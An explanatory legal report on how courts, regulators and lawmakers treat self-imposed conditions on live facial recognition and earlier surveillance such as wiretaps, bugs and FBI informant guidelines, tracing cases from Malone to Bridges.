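# Self-imposed conditions on surveillance, biometric and AI systems: how courts, regulators and lawmakers treat them when no statute yet exists

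## What are self-imposed conditions, and who might later judge them?

Police forces, shops and government departments often start using a new surveillance technology years before any legislature passes a law on it, and many write their own rules in the meantime. A police force may decide that its face-scanning cameras will look only for people with an outstanding arrest warrant. The company that sells the software may forbid its customers to use it to monitor protests. Each rule is a *self-imposed condition*, a limit on a system's use that the organisation using it (the *deployer*) or the company that makes or provides it (the *supplier*) adopts without any legal duty to do so.

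A self-imposed rule comes from the organisation it governs, but staff may still have to follow it. Sussex Police's *Live Facial Recognition Standard Operating Procedure*, for example, requires officers, staff and volunteers to comply with force policy. But the force can rewrite that policy at any time, and a passer-by has no obvious way to enforce it. The effect of such rules therefore depends a good deal on how judges, regulators and parliaments treat them.

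### How live facial recognition works

Many of the disputes over self-imposed conditions concern live facial recognition, which scans the faces of people passing a camera and compares them at once with a list of wanted faces. Thirteen police forces in England and Wales had used it by November 2025, according to a government factsheet, *Police use of facial recognition* (2025). The national guidance for those forces, the College of Policing's *Live facial recognition*, describes the process in technical stages, which come down to this:

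1. Officers compile a watchlist, mostly from photographs of people in custody. Software turns each face into a set of numbers, called a biometric template.
2. A camera on a van or lamppost films people as they walk past.
3. The software picks out each face in the video and makes a template of that too.
4. It compares the new template with those on the watchlist and gives each pair a similarity score.
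5. If a score reaches a threshold that the police have chosen, the system sends an alert.
6. An officer compares the two pictures and decides whether to approach the person.

On 6 January 2026 the Metropolitan Police ran live facial recognition cameras for six hours on the High Street in Ilford, with 16,843 images on the watchlist. The force's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) reports about 18,285 faces scanned, 12 alerts, all correct, and seven arrests.

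The threshold in step 5 is easy to overlook, but lowering it helps the system find more wanted people and also leads to more stops of innocent ones. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) measured this trade-off. The laboratory took video of 401 recruits walking past police cameras in London and Cardiff, about 4,000 walks in total, and ran it through one supplier's software against 180,000 custody photographs. It then estimated the false alert rate for shorter watchlists by scaling down the false alerts in proportion to watchlist size.

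| Threshold | Wanted people found | False alerts, 18,000 images on the list | False alerts, 1,800 images on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 1 in 830 | 1 in 8,300 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 19,000 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 1 in 5,700 | 1 in 57,000 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 1 in 20,000 | under 1 in 100,000 |

False alert rates differed between demographic groups. At a threshold of 50 and a list of 18,000 images, the laboratory's figures imply a false alert for roughly one Black woman in 375, well above the College of Policing's suggested ceiling of 1 in 1,000. With a list of 1,800, the same threshold would meet that ceiling. At a threshold of 55 the differences between groups were not statistically significant, but the test produced only seven false alerts, too few to reveal much. The numbers from street use are also small. In the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*,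 the Metropolitan Police reported a false alert rate of 0.0003% from more than three million faces, and eight out of ten of those alerts involved Black people. No statute in England fixes the threshold or the length of the list, so the police choose both.

### The common kinds of condition

Most conditions apply to one of the steps above. The most important for the public is who may go on the watchlist. Under the College of Policing's *Watchlist* (2022), the permitted groups include suspects, people wanted by the courts, missing people at increased risk and people who pose a risk of harm. Forces may also add victims, witnesses and a suspect's close associates, but only in exceptional cases and with written reasons. Officers should load the list no more than 24 hours before the deployment.

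Conditions on where and when a system is used usually come with a rule about who must authorise it. The College of Policing wants an officer of at least superintendent rank to authorise each deployment in writing. In an emergency, an inspector can authorise it until a superintendent confirms or stops it. The College also says that the system should almost instantly delete the template of anyone who does not match, and that forces should delete false alerts within 31 days. Human review is step 6, the promise that a person, not the software, decides whom to stop.

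Public notice means signs near the cameras, posts on social media and published policies. *IE Facial Recognition Policy V2.0* commits Immigration Enforcement, the part of the British interior ministry that polices immigration law, to publishing where it may use the cameras and whom it may look for. Audit means checking afterwards, using a target rate for false alerts, independent tests of the supplier's accuracy claims and a public log of deployments.

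A force's policy document usually mixes these voluntary limits with legal duties, and the two look alike. For example, no statute contains the 24-hour rule, but the Data Protection Act 2018 requires the data protection impact assessment in the same document.

Suppliers do not run the cameras, so they set conditions through the contract, by listing uses that the customer must avoid, or through the product, for example by building in a minimum threshold. A supplier can cut off a customer who breaks the terms, which is a faster sanction than anything a passer-by could obtain. But the supplier has to find out about the breach first, and it may not want to lose the sale. People whose faces the system scans are not parties to the contract and can rarely enforce it. Funders can also set conditions. The Home Office, the interior ministry, requires independent bias tests of any police facial recognition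 algorithm it pays for.

### Why a "legal vacuum" is rarely complete

Facial recognition spread "despite any specific legislation governing" its use, in the words of *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026), a submission by the British civil liberties group Big Brother Watch. The Home Office insisted in *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) that a legal framework already existed. Both were right, because a legal vacuum is the absence of a statute written for the technology, and general law still applies. For the police in England and Wales, that means common law powers to prevent and detect crime, plus statutes on police evidence, human rights, equality, data protection and surveillance cameras. The Home Office conceded that this is hard to follow. To understand the cameras on their high street, residents of Croydon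 in south London would typically have to read four pieces of legislation, a national guidance document, and the local force's policies and impact assessments. By contrast, Parliament has set out when the police may take DNA and fingerprints and how long they may keep them.

A shop that scans faces for known thieves has no policing powers and, as a private body, generally owes its customers no duties under human rights law. It still has to comply with data protection law, and the Information Commissioner's Office, the privacy regulator, can order changes or impose fines. Consumer law matters where a company has made a public promise, because a company that breaks its own privacy policy may have misled its customers. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against such deceptive practices. Someone harmed by careless use can also sue for negligence, but this is slower, and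 they have to show that the deployer owed them a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused the harm. If the deployer ignored a rule it had set for itself, that rule can help to show what reasonable care would have been.

### Two constitutional tests

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life against interference by public authorities. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2024), an interference is allowed only if it is "in accordance with the law", pursues a listed aim such as preventing crime, and is necessary in a democratic society, which is where judges consider proportionality. To meet the first condition, the measure needs a basis in domestic law, which the court in *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden* contrasted with a mere practice that has no specific legal basis. The law must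 also be accessible to the people it affects and foreseeable in its effects, a requirement that the judges in *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* called the quality of law. The court applied these ideas to facial recognition in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), after Moscow police had used the technology to identify and arrest a peaceful protester. The judges had "strong doubts" about legality, as 5 Essex's *The Data Brief*, a barristers' newsletter, reports. Russian law did not limit the situations or purposes for which police could use facial recognition, or the categories of people they could target, and the government could point to no authorisation procedure. The conditions that British forces write for themselves cover much the same points, but it is still unclear how far a force's own policy can make up for gaps in the law.

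The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, so an American judge first asks whether a search took place. Under *Katz v. United States* (1967), the government generally conducts a search when it intrudes on an expectation of privacy that the person really held and that society accepts as reasonable. Police generally need a warrant for a search, but if there was no search, the Amendment places no limit on them, whatever their internal rules. *Katz* also denied protection to what people knowingly expose to the public, which makes it hard to challenge the scanning of a face in the street. The Supreme Court has since shown that this principle has limits. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it treated the collection of a week or more of a person's phone location records as a search. The two systems therefore consider a police force's written conditions at different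 stages. Under the Convention, the conditions can bear on whether the interference had a proper legal basis, but they have no obvious place in the first American question, which is about the intrusion.

### Four things that can happen to a condition

*Hardening* is the process by which a voluntary condition becomes binding. A condition has hardened when the same limit appears, in recognisable words, in a statute, statutory code or court order that the deployer cannot repeal. England and Wales may soon provide a test case. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published on 4 November, announced that the government intends to legislate and to create an independent oversight body. The condition requiring a superintendent's signature will have hardened if the eventual Act includes it, but not if the Act leaves the rank to each force.

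A condition can also serve as *evidence of compliance* without changing its status, as when a court or regulator relies on the policy in its reasons for finding the deployer's conduct lawful. The same policy can count against a deployer that ignored it. English courts have ruled against South Wales Police and in favour of the Metropolitan Police on their use of live facial recognition.

*Lock-in* occurs when an early, weak standard persists because people have come to rely on it or see no need for a better one. It is the hardest of the four to observe, since it is partly a claim about a law that nobody passed. A long delay in legislating is weak evidence of lock-in, because legislatures are slow anyway. Better evidence would be a minister who cites the voluntary rules as the reason not to legislate, or a statute that copies the weak rule after lawmakers had the option of a stronger one. In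 the second case, the condition has both hardened and locked in.

*Drift* occurs when a body widens, loosens or drops a condition it wrote. It can be detected by comparing two dated versions of the same policy, or by comparing the policy with records of practice. Drift is harder to identify when a condition is vague, because practice can then change a lot without any amendment to the text. In the Metropolitan Police log, the threshold stayed at 0.64 (on a different scale from the one in the table above) from January to the end of August 2026, while the watchlist grew from 16,843 images to 18,749. That growth is hard to call drift because the College of Policing asks only that a list not be "excessive".

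### An invented example

Suppose that Eastmere, an invented English town with its own police force, buys live facial recognition. The force publishes five conditions:

1. The watchlist will hold only people wanted by a court for a violent or sexual offence.
2. Cameras will operate only in the two main shopping streets, with a superintendent's written approval each day.
3. The system will delete unmatched faces at once, and the force will delete false alerts within 24 hours.
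4. An officer will compare both pictures before approaching anyone.
5. An outside laboratory will test the system every year, and the force will publish the results.

Two years later a man learns that officers put him on the watchlist because he had witnessed a fight. He can ask the High Court for judicial review on two grounds. First, he can argue that the force broke its published policy, which English public bodies generally may not do without good reason. This argument depends on the town's stricter rule, because national guidance might have allowed his inclusion as an exception. Second, he can argue that the policy left officers so much discretion that the whole scheme was not "in accordance with the law". If he wins on the first ground, the judge might rule only on his inclusion, but if he wins on the second, the force might have to switch the cameras off until it has better rules.

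The force then takes the cameras to a demonstration outside the town hall. The same court could hear a complaint about this, now on grounds of freedom of expression and assembly as well as privacy. In *Glukhin*, the judges accepted that facial recognition can deter people from protesting. Parliament could also write condition 2, the superintendent's approval, into an Act, and Eastmere could then no longer waive it.

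Condition 3 quietly changes from 24 hours to 31 days. The Information Commissioner's Office can intervene, but it may find little to object to because 31 days is the national recommendation, and quite possibly nobody has broken the law.

If an officer breaches condition 4 by skipping the comparison and arrests the wrong woman, she can complain, and the Independent Office for Police Conduct, which investigates serious cases, may look into it. She can also sue for false imprisonment. An arrest requires reasonable grounds whatever the force's policy, so the judge would decide whether the officer had them and treat the skipped check as evidence. If the false alerts mainly affected Black residents, a court could also ask whether the force had met its statutory duty to consider equality.

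Finally, the force drops the yearly test to save money. That equality duty might still oblige it to check for bias somehow, but no regulator has an obvious power to make it keep this promise. A parliamentary committee could question the chief constable in public. The Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026), announced on 25 November, is an examination of police technology of roughly this kind. Such a committee can embarrass a force and recommend a law, but it cannot fine anyone.

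Much of this would change if Eastmere were in the United States. A defendant arrested after an alert would ask the judge to exclude the evidence, and the judge would first decide whether the scan was a search. If it was not, breaking all five conditions would not by itself violate the Fourth Amendment. The conditions would be more likely to gain force through the city council or the state legislature, either of which could make them law or ban the cameras.

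## What became of the rules that police and intelligence agencies once wrote for wiretaps, bugs and informants?

British police tapped telephones for most of the twentieth century under rules that ministers had written for themselves. They also planted hidden microphones under Home Office guidelines. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, kept some of its rules secret until a court case in 2014. In the United States, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) has investigated political groups since 1976 under guidelines from the Attorney General, the head of the Justice Department. Parliament has since put much of the British rules into statute, but the FBI's rules are guidelines that an Attorney General can rewrite.

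### British telephone tapping before 1985

Until 1937 the Post Office, a government department that ran the telephones, tapped lines when the police asked. Officials believed any telephone operator could lawfully do this. That year the Home Secretary and the minister for the Post Office decided, as a matter of policy, that each tap needed a warrant signed by a Secretary of State. Ministers had signed such warrants for opening letters since at least 1663, but no Act expressly gave them the power. The Committee of Privy Councillors (1957), a group of senior public figures led by Lord Birkett, concluded that the power's origin "can only be surmised". They still recommended that tapping continue under the existing safeguards, and later governments promised Parliament they would follow the report.

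By 1980 the rules for police taps were detailed, as the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Malone v. the United Kingdom* (1984) records:

- The offence had to be "really serious". Usually this meant that a first offender could expect three years in prison, or that the crime involved many people or a risk of violence.
- Ordinary methods of investigation had to have failed or be unlikely to succeed.
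- There had to be good reason to expect an arrest and a conviction.
- A senior police officer applied, a senior civil servant checked the application, and the Home Secretary signed the warrant.
- A warrant specified the telephone number and lasted up to two months. The Home Secretary could renew it for a month at a time.
- The police never used the recordings as evidence in court.

Between 1969 and 1979 the Home Secretary seems to have shown restraint, generally granting a little over 400 telephone warrants a year in England and Wales. But ministers could also widen the rules without an Act of Parliament. In April 1982 the Home Secretary accepted a judge's recommendation and told Parliament that "serious" would now cover some lesser offences with very large financial rewards.

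James Malone, an antique dealer on trial for handling stolen goods, learned in 1978 from a detective's notebook that the police had intercepted one of his calls. He sued, and in *Malone v Metropolitan Police Commissioner* (1979) the judge, Sir Robert Megarry, ruled against him. Megarry held that tapping on Post Office premises involved no trespass and that English law recognised no general right of privacy, so the police needed no legal power to tap and could do it "simply because there is nothing to make it unlawful". But he also noted that the safeguards were unenforceable and that the government could alter them without warning, and said that the subject "cries out for legislation".

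Governments of both main parties disagreed. Eight days after the ruling, the Labour Home Secretary, Merlyn Rees, told MPs that the existing safeguards were adequate, according to Hansard (1979), the official record of Parliament. His Conservative successor, William Whitelaw, restated the rules in a White Paper, a formal policy document, in April 1980. Statewatch's *Telephone tapping* (1980) criticised the White Paper's "mere eight pages" for leaving more questions open than they answered. Whitelaw appointed a senior judge to monitor the system but refused to legislate. He argued that the published safeguards were sufficient and that a statute would let courts inquire into secret operations. In 1981 the government rejected a Royal Commission's call for a statute and defeated an attempt to put conditions like those in the White Paper into a telecommunications bill. Ministers were now citing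 the voluntary rules as a reason not to legislate, which is good evidence of lock-in.

### Why Strasbourg did not count the practice as law

Malone took his case to Strasbourg, where the judges held unanimously on 2 August 1984 that the tapping had violated Article 8. They accepted that the government had published its procedures and that these kept the number of warrants fairly low. They also accepted that a suspect need not be able to foresee when the police will listen. But they held that the law itself had to protect people against arbitrary interference by setting out how much discretion officials had and how they could use it.

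The government replied that a statute already did this. Under section 80 of the Post Office Act 1969, ministers could require the Post Office to hand over communications "for the like purposes and in the like manner" as before. The government read those words as fixing the main features of the 1968 practice, so that only Parliament could change them. But ministers had twice widened the definition of serious crime since 1969 without going to Parliament, and the White Paper did not mention section 80 as a limit on warrants. The judges declined to settle what the section meant. They found it enough that nobody could say with reasonable certainty which rules bound ministers and which ones ministers could change.

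The judges accepted that detailed procedures can sit outside the law, provided that the law sets the limits of the discretion. A rule cannot set those limits if its author can change it at will. For example, the Post Office gave the police records from "metering", the recording of numbers dialled, only if they were essential to an inquiry into serious crime and unobtainable elsewhere, and the Home Secretary had told Parliament so. But no legal rule imposed this condition, so the court held that the practice was not "in accordance with the law", even though English law allowed it. English judges later faced a harder version of the problem in *Bridges*, on a police force's own facial recognition policy.

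The court found no adequate law, so it did not decide whether the safeguards were good enough. One judge, Louis-Edmond Pettiti, would also have held that the lack of judicial control was a violation. Because his colleagues left that point open, the British government could comply with the ruling and still let ministers issue the warrants.

### How much of the old practice the 1985 Act kept

According to Hansard (1984), ministers promised a bill on 19 March, more than four months before they lost the case. The new Home Secretary, Leon Brittan, cited this promise when he denied that the litigation alone had forced him to legislate, according to Hansard (1985). Whitelaw acknowledged in Hansard (1985) that the House of Lords had also played a part. But the promise came a month after the Strasbourg hearing and more than a year after the European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined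 cases first, had found a breach by eleven votes to none. Ministers had good reason to expect defeat, so the court probably mattered more than the dates suggest.

The Interception of Communications Act 1985 wrote down some of the old rules for police taps and left out others:

| Subject | Administrative practice | 1985 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorises | Home Secretary, by personal signature | The same, except that a senior official can sign in an urgent case the minister has approved |
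| Serious crime | Three-year test, or many people, violence or very large rewards | Nearly the same |
| Other methods | Must have failed or be unlikely to succeed | Minister must take into account whether other means could reasonably work |
| Arrest and conviction | Must be likely | No such condition |
| Duration | Two months, then one month at a time | The same |
| Oversight | A judge appointed by the government as monitor | A statutory commissioner, and a tribunal that could cancel warrants and award compensation |

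The government deliberately left the conditions out of the Act. Brittan assured MPs that ministers would go on applying them (Hansard, 1985). The opposition wanted them in the Act but lost the vote by 183 to 243 (Hansard, 2 April 1985). Its spokesman, Gerald Kaufman, had objected that "Assurances given to Parliament by Ministers are not the law." In March, Brittan had said that the limits on "serious crime" were difficult to put into statutory form, but three weeks later he offered a definition taken from the White Paper. He had some reason for caution, because the existing definition in police legislation would have allowed more tapping than ministers permitted in practice.

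MPs also debated whether a High Court judge should issue the warrants. Supporters cited the Royal Commission and practice in Canada, Denmark and Austria, and argued that judges who could be trusted with search warrants could be trusted with taps. David Waddington, the minister of state, replied that a search was a public act that usually produced evidence for a trial, whereas a tap was secret and its results never reached court. He thought the decision belonged to a Home Secretary who answered to Parliament. The amendment's sponsor withdrew it. Parliament had considered the stronger rule and kept the weaker one, so the old practice became law and lasted. Ministers still issued the warrants under the *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000* (2000), which replaced the 1985 Act, and the European Court of Human Rights accepted the arrangement for targeted taps in *Kennedy v. the United Kingdom*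 (2010).

The veteran Labour MP Tony Benn said that the bill changed nothing "except the basis of authority". But it also made unlawful interception a crime and created a tribunal to hear complaints, which was a new safeguard at least on paper. The tribunal did not tell people whether their telephones had been tapped unless it found a breach, and in about fifteen years it upheld no complaint. That record could mean that ministers obeyed the Act or that the tribunal's remit was too narrow to catch them. Benn was right that ministers had nearly as much discretion as before, though they now needed Parliament to extend it.

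### Hidden microphones

The 1985 Act did not cover bugging, because *Malone* had concerned telephones. Home Office guidelines, which Brittan had tightened on 19 December 1984, still governed microphones in suspects' houses. The conditions closely resembled those for taps. The investigation had to concern serious crime, ordinary methods had to have failed or be unlikely to succeed, and the device had to be likely to lead to an arrest and conviction or prevent terrorism. A chief constable, not a minister, authorised the most intrusive uses. Officers could not use a bug to avoid needing a telephone warrant.

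In January 1993 South Yorkshire Police attached a microphone to the Sheffield home of a man they suspected of dealing in heroin. They recorded a visitor, Sultan Khan, admitting that he had helped to import the drug. Khan pleaded guilty after the trial judge admitted the recording as evidence, and then appealed. In 1996 the House of Lords, then the highest court, upheld the conviction even though the police had trespassed to fit the device. Lord Nolan, one of the judges, called it "astonishing" that no statute regulated police use of such devices.

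In *Khan v. the United Kingdom* (2000), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of Article 8 because the guidelines were not legally binding and the public had no direct access to them. Brittan had placed a copy in the House of Commons library, but that was evidently not enough. The court also held that the recording had not made Khan's trial unfair, so the ruling did not undo his conviction.

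By then Parliament had already passed the Police Act 1997. Chief constables kept the power to authorise bugs, and the Act's definition of serious crime followed the 1985 definition almost word for word. The government's bill would have had a judicial commissioner review authorisations only afterwards. Peers defeated the government on this in January 1997, and the final Act required the commissioner's approval in advance for bugs in homes, hotel bedrooms and offices, except in urgent cases. Parliament thus partly adopted for bugs the prior approval by a judge that MPs had declined to force through for telephone taps in 1985. The court rulings helped to put a statute on the agenda, but the strength of the safeguard depended on votes in Parliament.

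### Secret rules at GCHQ and MI5

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was collecting vast amounts of internet communications and sharing some of them with GCHQ. Liberty, Privacy International and other campaign groups complained to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a special court that hears claims against the British intelligence agencies and can sit in secret. They argued that GCHQ could use American material to avoid the British warrant system.

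The government said that internal rules prevented this, but it had never published them. After the tribunal examined them in closed hearings, the government agreed to disclose a short summary. Under the rules, an agency could normally ask a foreign government for raw intercepted messages only if a minister had already issued a warrant for them and the agency could not obtain them itself. Without a warrant, it could ask only if the request was not a deliberate way round the law. Foreign material had to receive the same protection as material the agency had intercepted itself.

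In December 2014 the tribunal ruled that, with this summary public, the arrangements for receiving American material were lawful. In February 2015 it added that they had been unlawful until the disclosure, its first ruling against an intelligence agency. Making the rules public was enough, and the agencies did not have to change their practice.

This is hard to reconcile with *Malone*, in which much fuller published rules had failed. The best explanation is the legal framework. By 2014 statutes required the agencies to have such arrangements, an independent commissioner checked them, and the tribunal could hear complaints. The internal rules added detail to a framework that the agencies could not remove. Even so, a government could put right years of illegality by releasing a few paragraphs during a lawsuit, so an agency has little reason to publish its rules before someone sues.

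The tribunal took the same approach in *Privacy International* (2016). The agencies had built up bulk personal datasets, large files mostly about people of no intelligence interest, and had collected records from telecoms companies of who communicated with whom. The tribunal held that both practices had violated Article 8 until the government acknowledged them publicly, in March and November 2015 respectively, and were lawful under Article 8 from then on.

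The UK Parliament soon passed the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (2016), which requires a Judicial Commissioner to approve an interception warrant after a minister has decided to issue it. This ended the arrangement that MPs had kept in 1985. The Act also required warrants for bulk datasets and restricted requests for foreign interception of people in Britain. In *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights accepted the rules on receiving foreign intelligence, which had by then moved from the summary into a statutory code. But it found that the UK's bulk interception regime before the 2016 Act had violated Article 8, partly because no independent body had authorised the warrants.

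The rules on informants developed in a similar way. The 2000 Act gave the authorisation of informants a statutory basis, but MI5, the domestic security service, kept an internal policy on when its agents could take part in crimes. In 2019 the tribunal upheld that policy by three votes to two, finding that the statute governing MI5 implied the necessary power. Although the government had won, it asked Parliament for an express power, perhaps because the majority was so narrow. The Covert Human Intelligence Sources (Criminal Conduct) Act 2021 provided one. A Judicial Commissioner must be told of each authorisation but need not approve it beforehand.

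### The FBI guidelines

Between 1956 and 1971 the FBI ran COINTELPRO, a set of secret programmes to disrupt political groups, many of which were lawful. A Senate committee under Frank Church investigated these abuses and recommended legislation. Before Congress acted, Attorney General Edward Levi issued guidelines on domestic security investigations in March 1976.

Levi limited domestic security investigations to activities that involved force or violence and broke federal law. Agents could open a 90-day preliminary investigation on an allegation, but they could not place new informants in a group during it. They needed a full investigation to do that, based on "specific and articulable facts" that suggested violence. The Justice Department reviewed full investigations every year. In December 1976 Levi added guidelines on informants. The number of domestic security cases fell sharply, although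 the FBI had already begun to close many of them.

In July 1979, the Carter administration proposed a statute, known as the charter, to define the FBI's powers and limits. Civil libertarians thought it left the Bureau too much freedom, and conservatives feared it would restrict agents too much. The bill expired with that Congress in 1980. Levi's guidelines had probably made the bill less urgent, since the worst practices appeared to have stopped.

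Later Attorneys General then loosened the rules:

- **1983:** William French Smith replaced Levi's threshold with a "reasonable indication" of a criminal enterprise, a standard well below the "probable cause" needed for a search warrant. He also allowed agents to look into statements that advocated crime.
- **2002:** After the attacks of 11 September 2001, John Ashcroft let agents attend any event open to the public in order to detect terrorism, without evidence against anyone there. They could keep only information related to possible crime or terrorism.
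- **2008:** Michael Mukasey created the "assessment", which needs an authorised purpose but no particular facts that point to wrongdoing. During an assessment, agents can follow people and recruit informants.

By their own terms, Mukasey's guidelines cannot be enforced in court. Each Attorney General published the new text, so the drift in the rules was public. In 2005 the Justice Department's inspector general found that agents had broken the informant guidelines at least once in 87% of the informant files examined.

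### Why the British rules became statute and the FBI's did not

British agencies needed statutes to keep using their methods lawfully. Under Article 8, surveillance without an adequate law is a violation, however careful the officials are. After *Malone*, continued tapping under the White Paper would have risked further defeats in court. The FBI faced no such threat over informants. In *Hoffa v. United States* (1966) and *United States v. White* (1971), the Supreme Court held that people who confide in someone take the risk that the listener is working for the government. Using informants this way is not a Fourth Amendment search, so the Bureau could do it under strict guidelines, loose ones or none.

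In 1967 the US Supreme Court brought electronic eavesdropping under the Fourth Amendment, and in 1968 Congress required a judge's order for wiretaps in criminal cases. In 1972 the Court rejected warrantless wiretaps of domestic groups on national security grounds. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 then created a special court for spying cases, a year before Carter proposed the FBI charter. Congress thus legislated on wiretaps but left informants to guidelines, and the main difference was how the courts had ruled on each.

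Political structure also matters, though it cannot be the main explanation. A British government with a majority can usually pass its own bill, and Brittan used that advantage to keep ministerial warrants. An American president has to win votes in an independent Congress, and the charter had too few supporters. But Whitelaw also had a majority, and he used it to block a statute. Scandal does not explain the difference either, since it produced only a committee report in Britain in 1957 and guidelines in the United States in 1976.

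Agencies do not always follow rules set in statute. In 2023 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal found that MI5 had kept people's data for years in breach of statutory safeguards. Parliament can also loosen such rules, as it did in 2024 when it relaxed the 2016 rules for datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy. But that took a bill, public debate and the consent of both Houses, whereas changing the FBI's rules in 2008 took only Mukasey's signature.

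## When does a police force's own policy count as law?

Without a statute on live facial recognition, police in England and Wales rely partly on rules they wrote themselves to argue that they are acting lawfully. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled against the police but accepted that a force's published policy can form part of the "law" that Article 8 requires. *Malone* might seem to rule this out, because a force can change its own policy at will. Six years later, after the police had rewritten their documents but with still no facial recognition statute from Parliament, Holgate and Farbey (2026) upheld a policy of the Metropolitan Police, London's main force, in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*.

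### The Cardiff case

South Wales Police led the national trials of live facial recognition. Between May 2017 and April 2019 the force used the cameras about 50 times and may have scanned around 500,000 faces. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, said he had come within range twice. On 21 December 2017 he was near a police van on Queen Street, a busy shopping street, and on 27 March 2018 he joined a protest outside a defence industry exhibition.

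The Queen Street watchlists held 919 people: one person suspected of a serious crime, 382 wanted on warrants, and 536 other suspects, in effect everyone suspected of a crime in the force's area. The system raised ten alerts, two of them wrong, and officers made two arrests. Bridges, supported by the campaign group Liberty, asked the High Court for judicial review. He lost in September 2019 but won on appeal in August 2020.

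### Three layers of rules

By the time of the appeal, both sides accepted that the common law gave the police the power to use the cameras. They disagreed about whether the rules on that power were clear enough to prevent arbitrary use. The High Court had found three layers of rules:

1. **Statute.** Under the Data Protection Act 2018, police may process biometric data to identify someone only if this is strictly necessary for law enforcement (or the person consents), and they need a policy document that explains how they comply.
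2. **A statutory code.** The Home Secretary issued the Surveillance Camera Code of Practice in 2013 under the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012. Chief officers must have regard to it. A breach is not in itself grounds for a prosecution or lawsuit, but a court can take it into account.
3. **The force's own documents.** These included a standard operating procedure, a policy on sensitive data and a report on each deployment.

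The High Court held that the three layers together were sufficient. It made allowance for the force still running a trial and possibly improving its policies later. The Court of Appeal found that allowance "a little curious", because an interference with privacy either is or is not in accordance with the law, even during a trial.

The police relied most heavily on *Catt*, a 2015 Supreme Court case. Officers had kept notes, in what they called an extremism database, on a peace campaigner who had attended demonstrations since 1948 and had no convictions. No statute dealt with the database, but the Supreme Court held that general data protection law, a statutory code on police information and administrative guidance gave it a sufficient legal basis. Lord Sumption, who wrote the main judgment, reasoned that the rules need not be in a statute if they operate within a framework of law and can be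 enforced effectively. That principle allows a self-imposed condition to count. The European Court of Human Rights later ruled for the campaigner because keeping the records was disproportionate, and it left Sumption's point undecided.

South Wales Police lost despite *Catt*, because the appeal judges accepted that a more intrusive practice needs more precise rules. They considered facial recognition more intrusive than the written notes in *Catt* but less intrusive than the retention of DNA and fingerprints, which the Strasbourg court had condemned in *S and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008). The technology was new and automated, it processed data that Parliament had classed as sensitive, and nearly all the people it scanned were of no interest to the police. But officers used it openly and did not have to touch anyone or enter their property.

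### The "who" and "where" questions

The judges confirmed that "in principle a police force's local policies can constitute relevant 'law'", provided the force publishes them. They took support from a Strasbourg ruling on Ashworth, a high-security psychiatric hospital whose policy on secluding patients had been clear enough. The critical issue was how much discretion the South Wales documents left to individual officers over who could go on a watchlist and where the cameras could operate.

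On the "who" question, the force's privacy impact assessment listed suspects, people wanted on warrants, vulnerable people and "other persons where intelligence is required". The judges thought the first three groups were objective but the last could cover anyone of interest to the police. A second impact assessment omitted the last group, but this did not help the force. The standard operating procedure instructed officers to consider the size of the list, the quality and source of each image, and their reasons for including it, but did not specify who was eligible. Its firmest limit, a maximum of 2,000 images, came from the force's contract for the software.

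The force's barrister could find almost nothing that limited where the technology could be used. The best passage said that the force, while testing the technology, had deployed it at all types of event, from music and sport to indoor arenas. The judges called this a "descriptive statement" that laid down no "normative requirement". Saying where the cameras had been used did not rule out using them anywhere else. As an example of a real limit, the judges mentioned a rule that officers must have reasonable grounds to think people on the watchlist will be at the location.

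They made a similar point about deletion. The system erased the data of anyone who did not match almost at once, before any officer could see it. The judges called this "crucial", and said the rules had to make clear that deletion was required, not merely describe it. If an engineer turned deletion off, the statement "The system deletes unmatched faces" would only become false, but under the rule "Officers must use the system only if it deletes unmatched faces", continuing to use the system would be a breach.

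The national rules did not fill the gaps. The 2018 Act required a proper law enforcement purpose but did not define a watchlist. The Surveillance Camera Code required forces to have a clear policy on whose details to include, but did not set out what that policy should contain. The Surveillance Camera Commissioner, a regulator without enforcement powers, published guidance in 2019 that had the same omission. That left both questions to the forces, and South Wales Police had left them to its officers.

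The judges declined to draft better rules or to decide whether these should be national or local. They also rejected Bridges's argument that the two deployments were disproportionate. They held that the effect on him was negligible and did not carry more weight because thousands of other people had also walked past the cameras. But they found the force's data protection assessment unlawful because it assumed that the scheme complied with Article 8. The force had also breached its equality duty, because it had never satisfied itself that the software was free of unacceptable racial or sex bias.

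The ruling is easier to reconcile with *Malone* than it first appears. *Malone* concerned secret interception, and it was unclear which rules bound ministers. South Wales Police used its cameras openly, under a data protection statute that the Information Commissioner and the courts can enforce, and English courts generally hold a public body to its published policy. However, a force can still replace its policy. Any new version would have to pass the same test, but the test is mainly about clarity, so a force could adopt rules that are precise and very permissive.

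### How the police rewrote their rules

The Home Secretary revised the Surveillance Camera Code with effect from January 2022. Under the new version, forces should publish the categories of people on their watchlists and their criteria for when and where to deploy, and should delete unmatched data instantly or almost instantly. Practices that had been described in one force's documents were now in a statutory code, which gave them slightly more legal force, though chief officers need only have regard to the code.

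In 2022 the College of Policing, the professional body for the police, published national guidance that dealt directly with the "who" question but kept some wide groups. Forces are expected to follow the guidance but can depart from it if they can justify it, so they still needed policies of their own.

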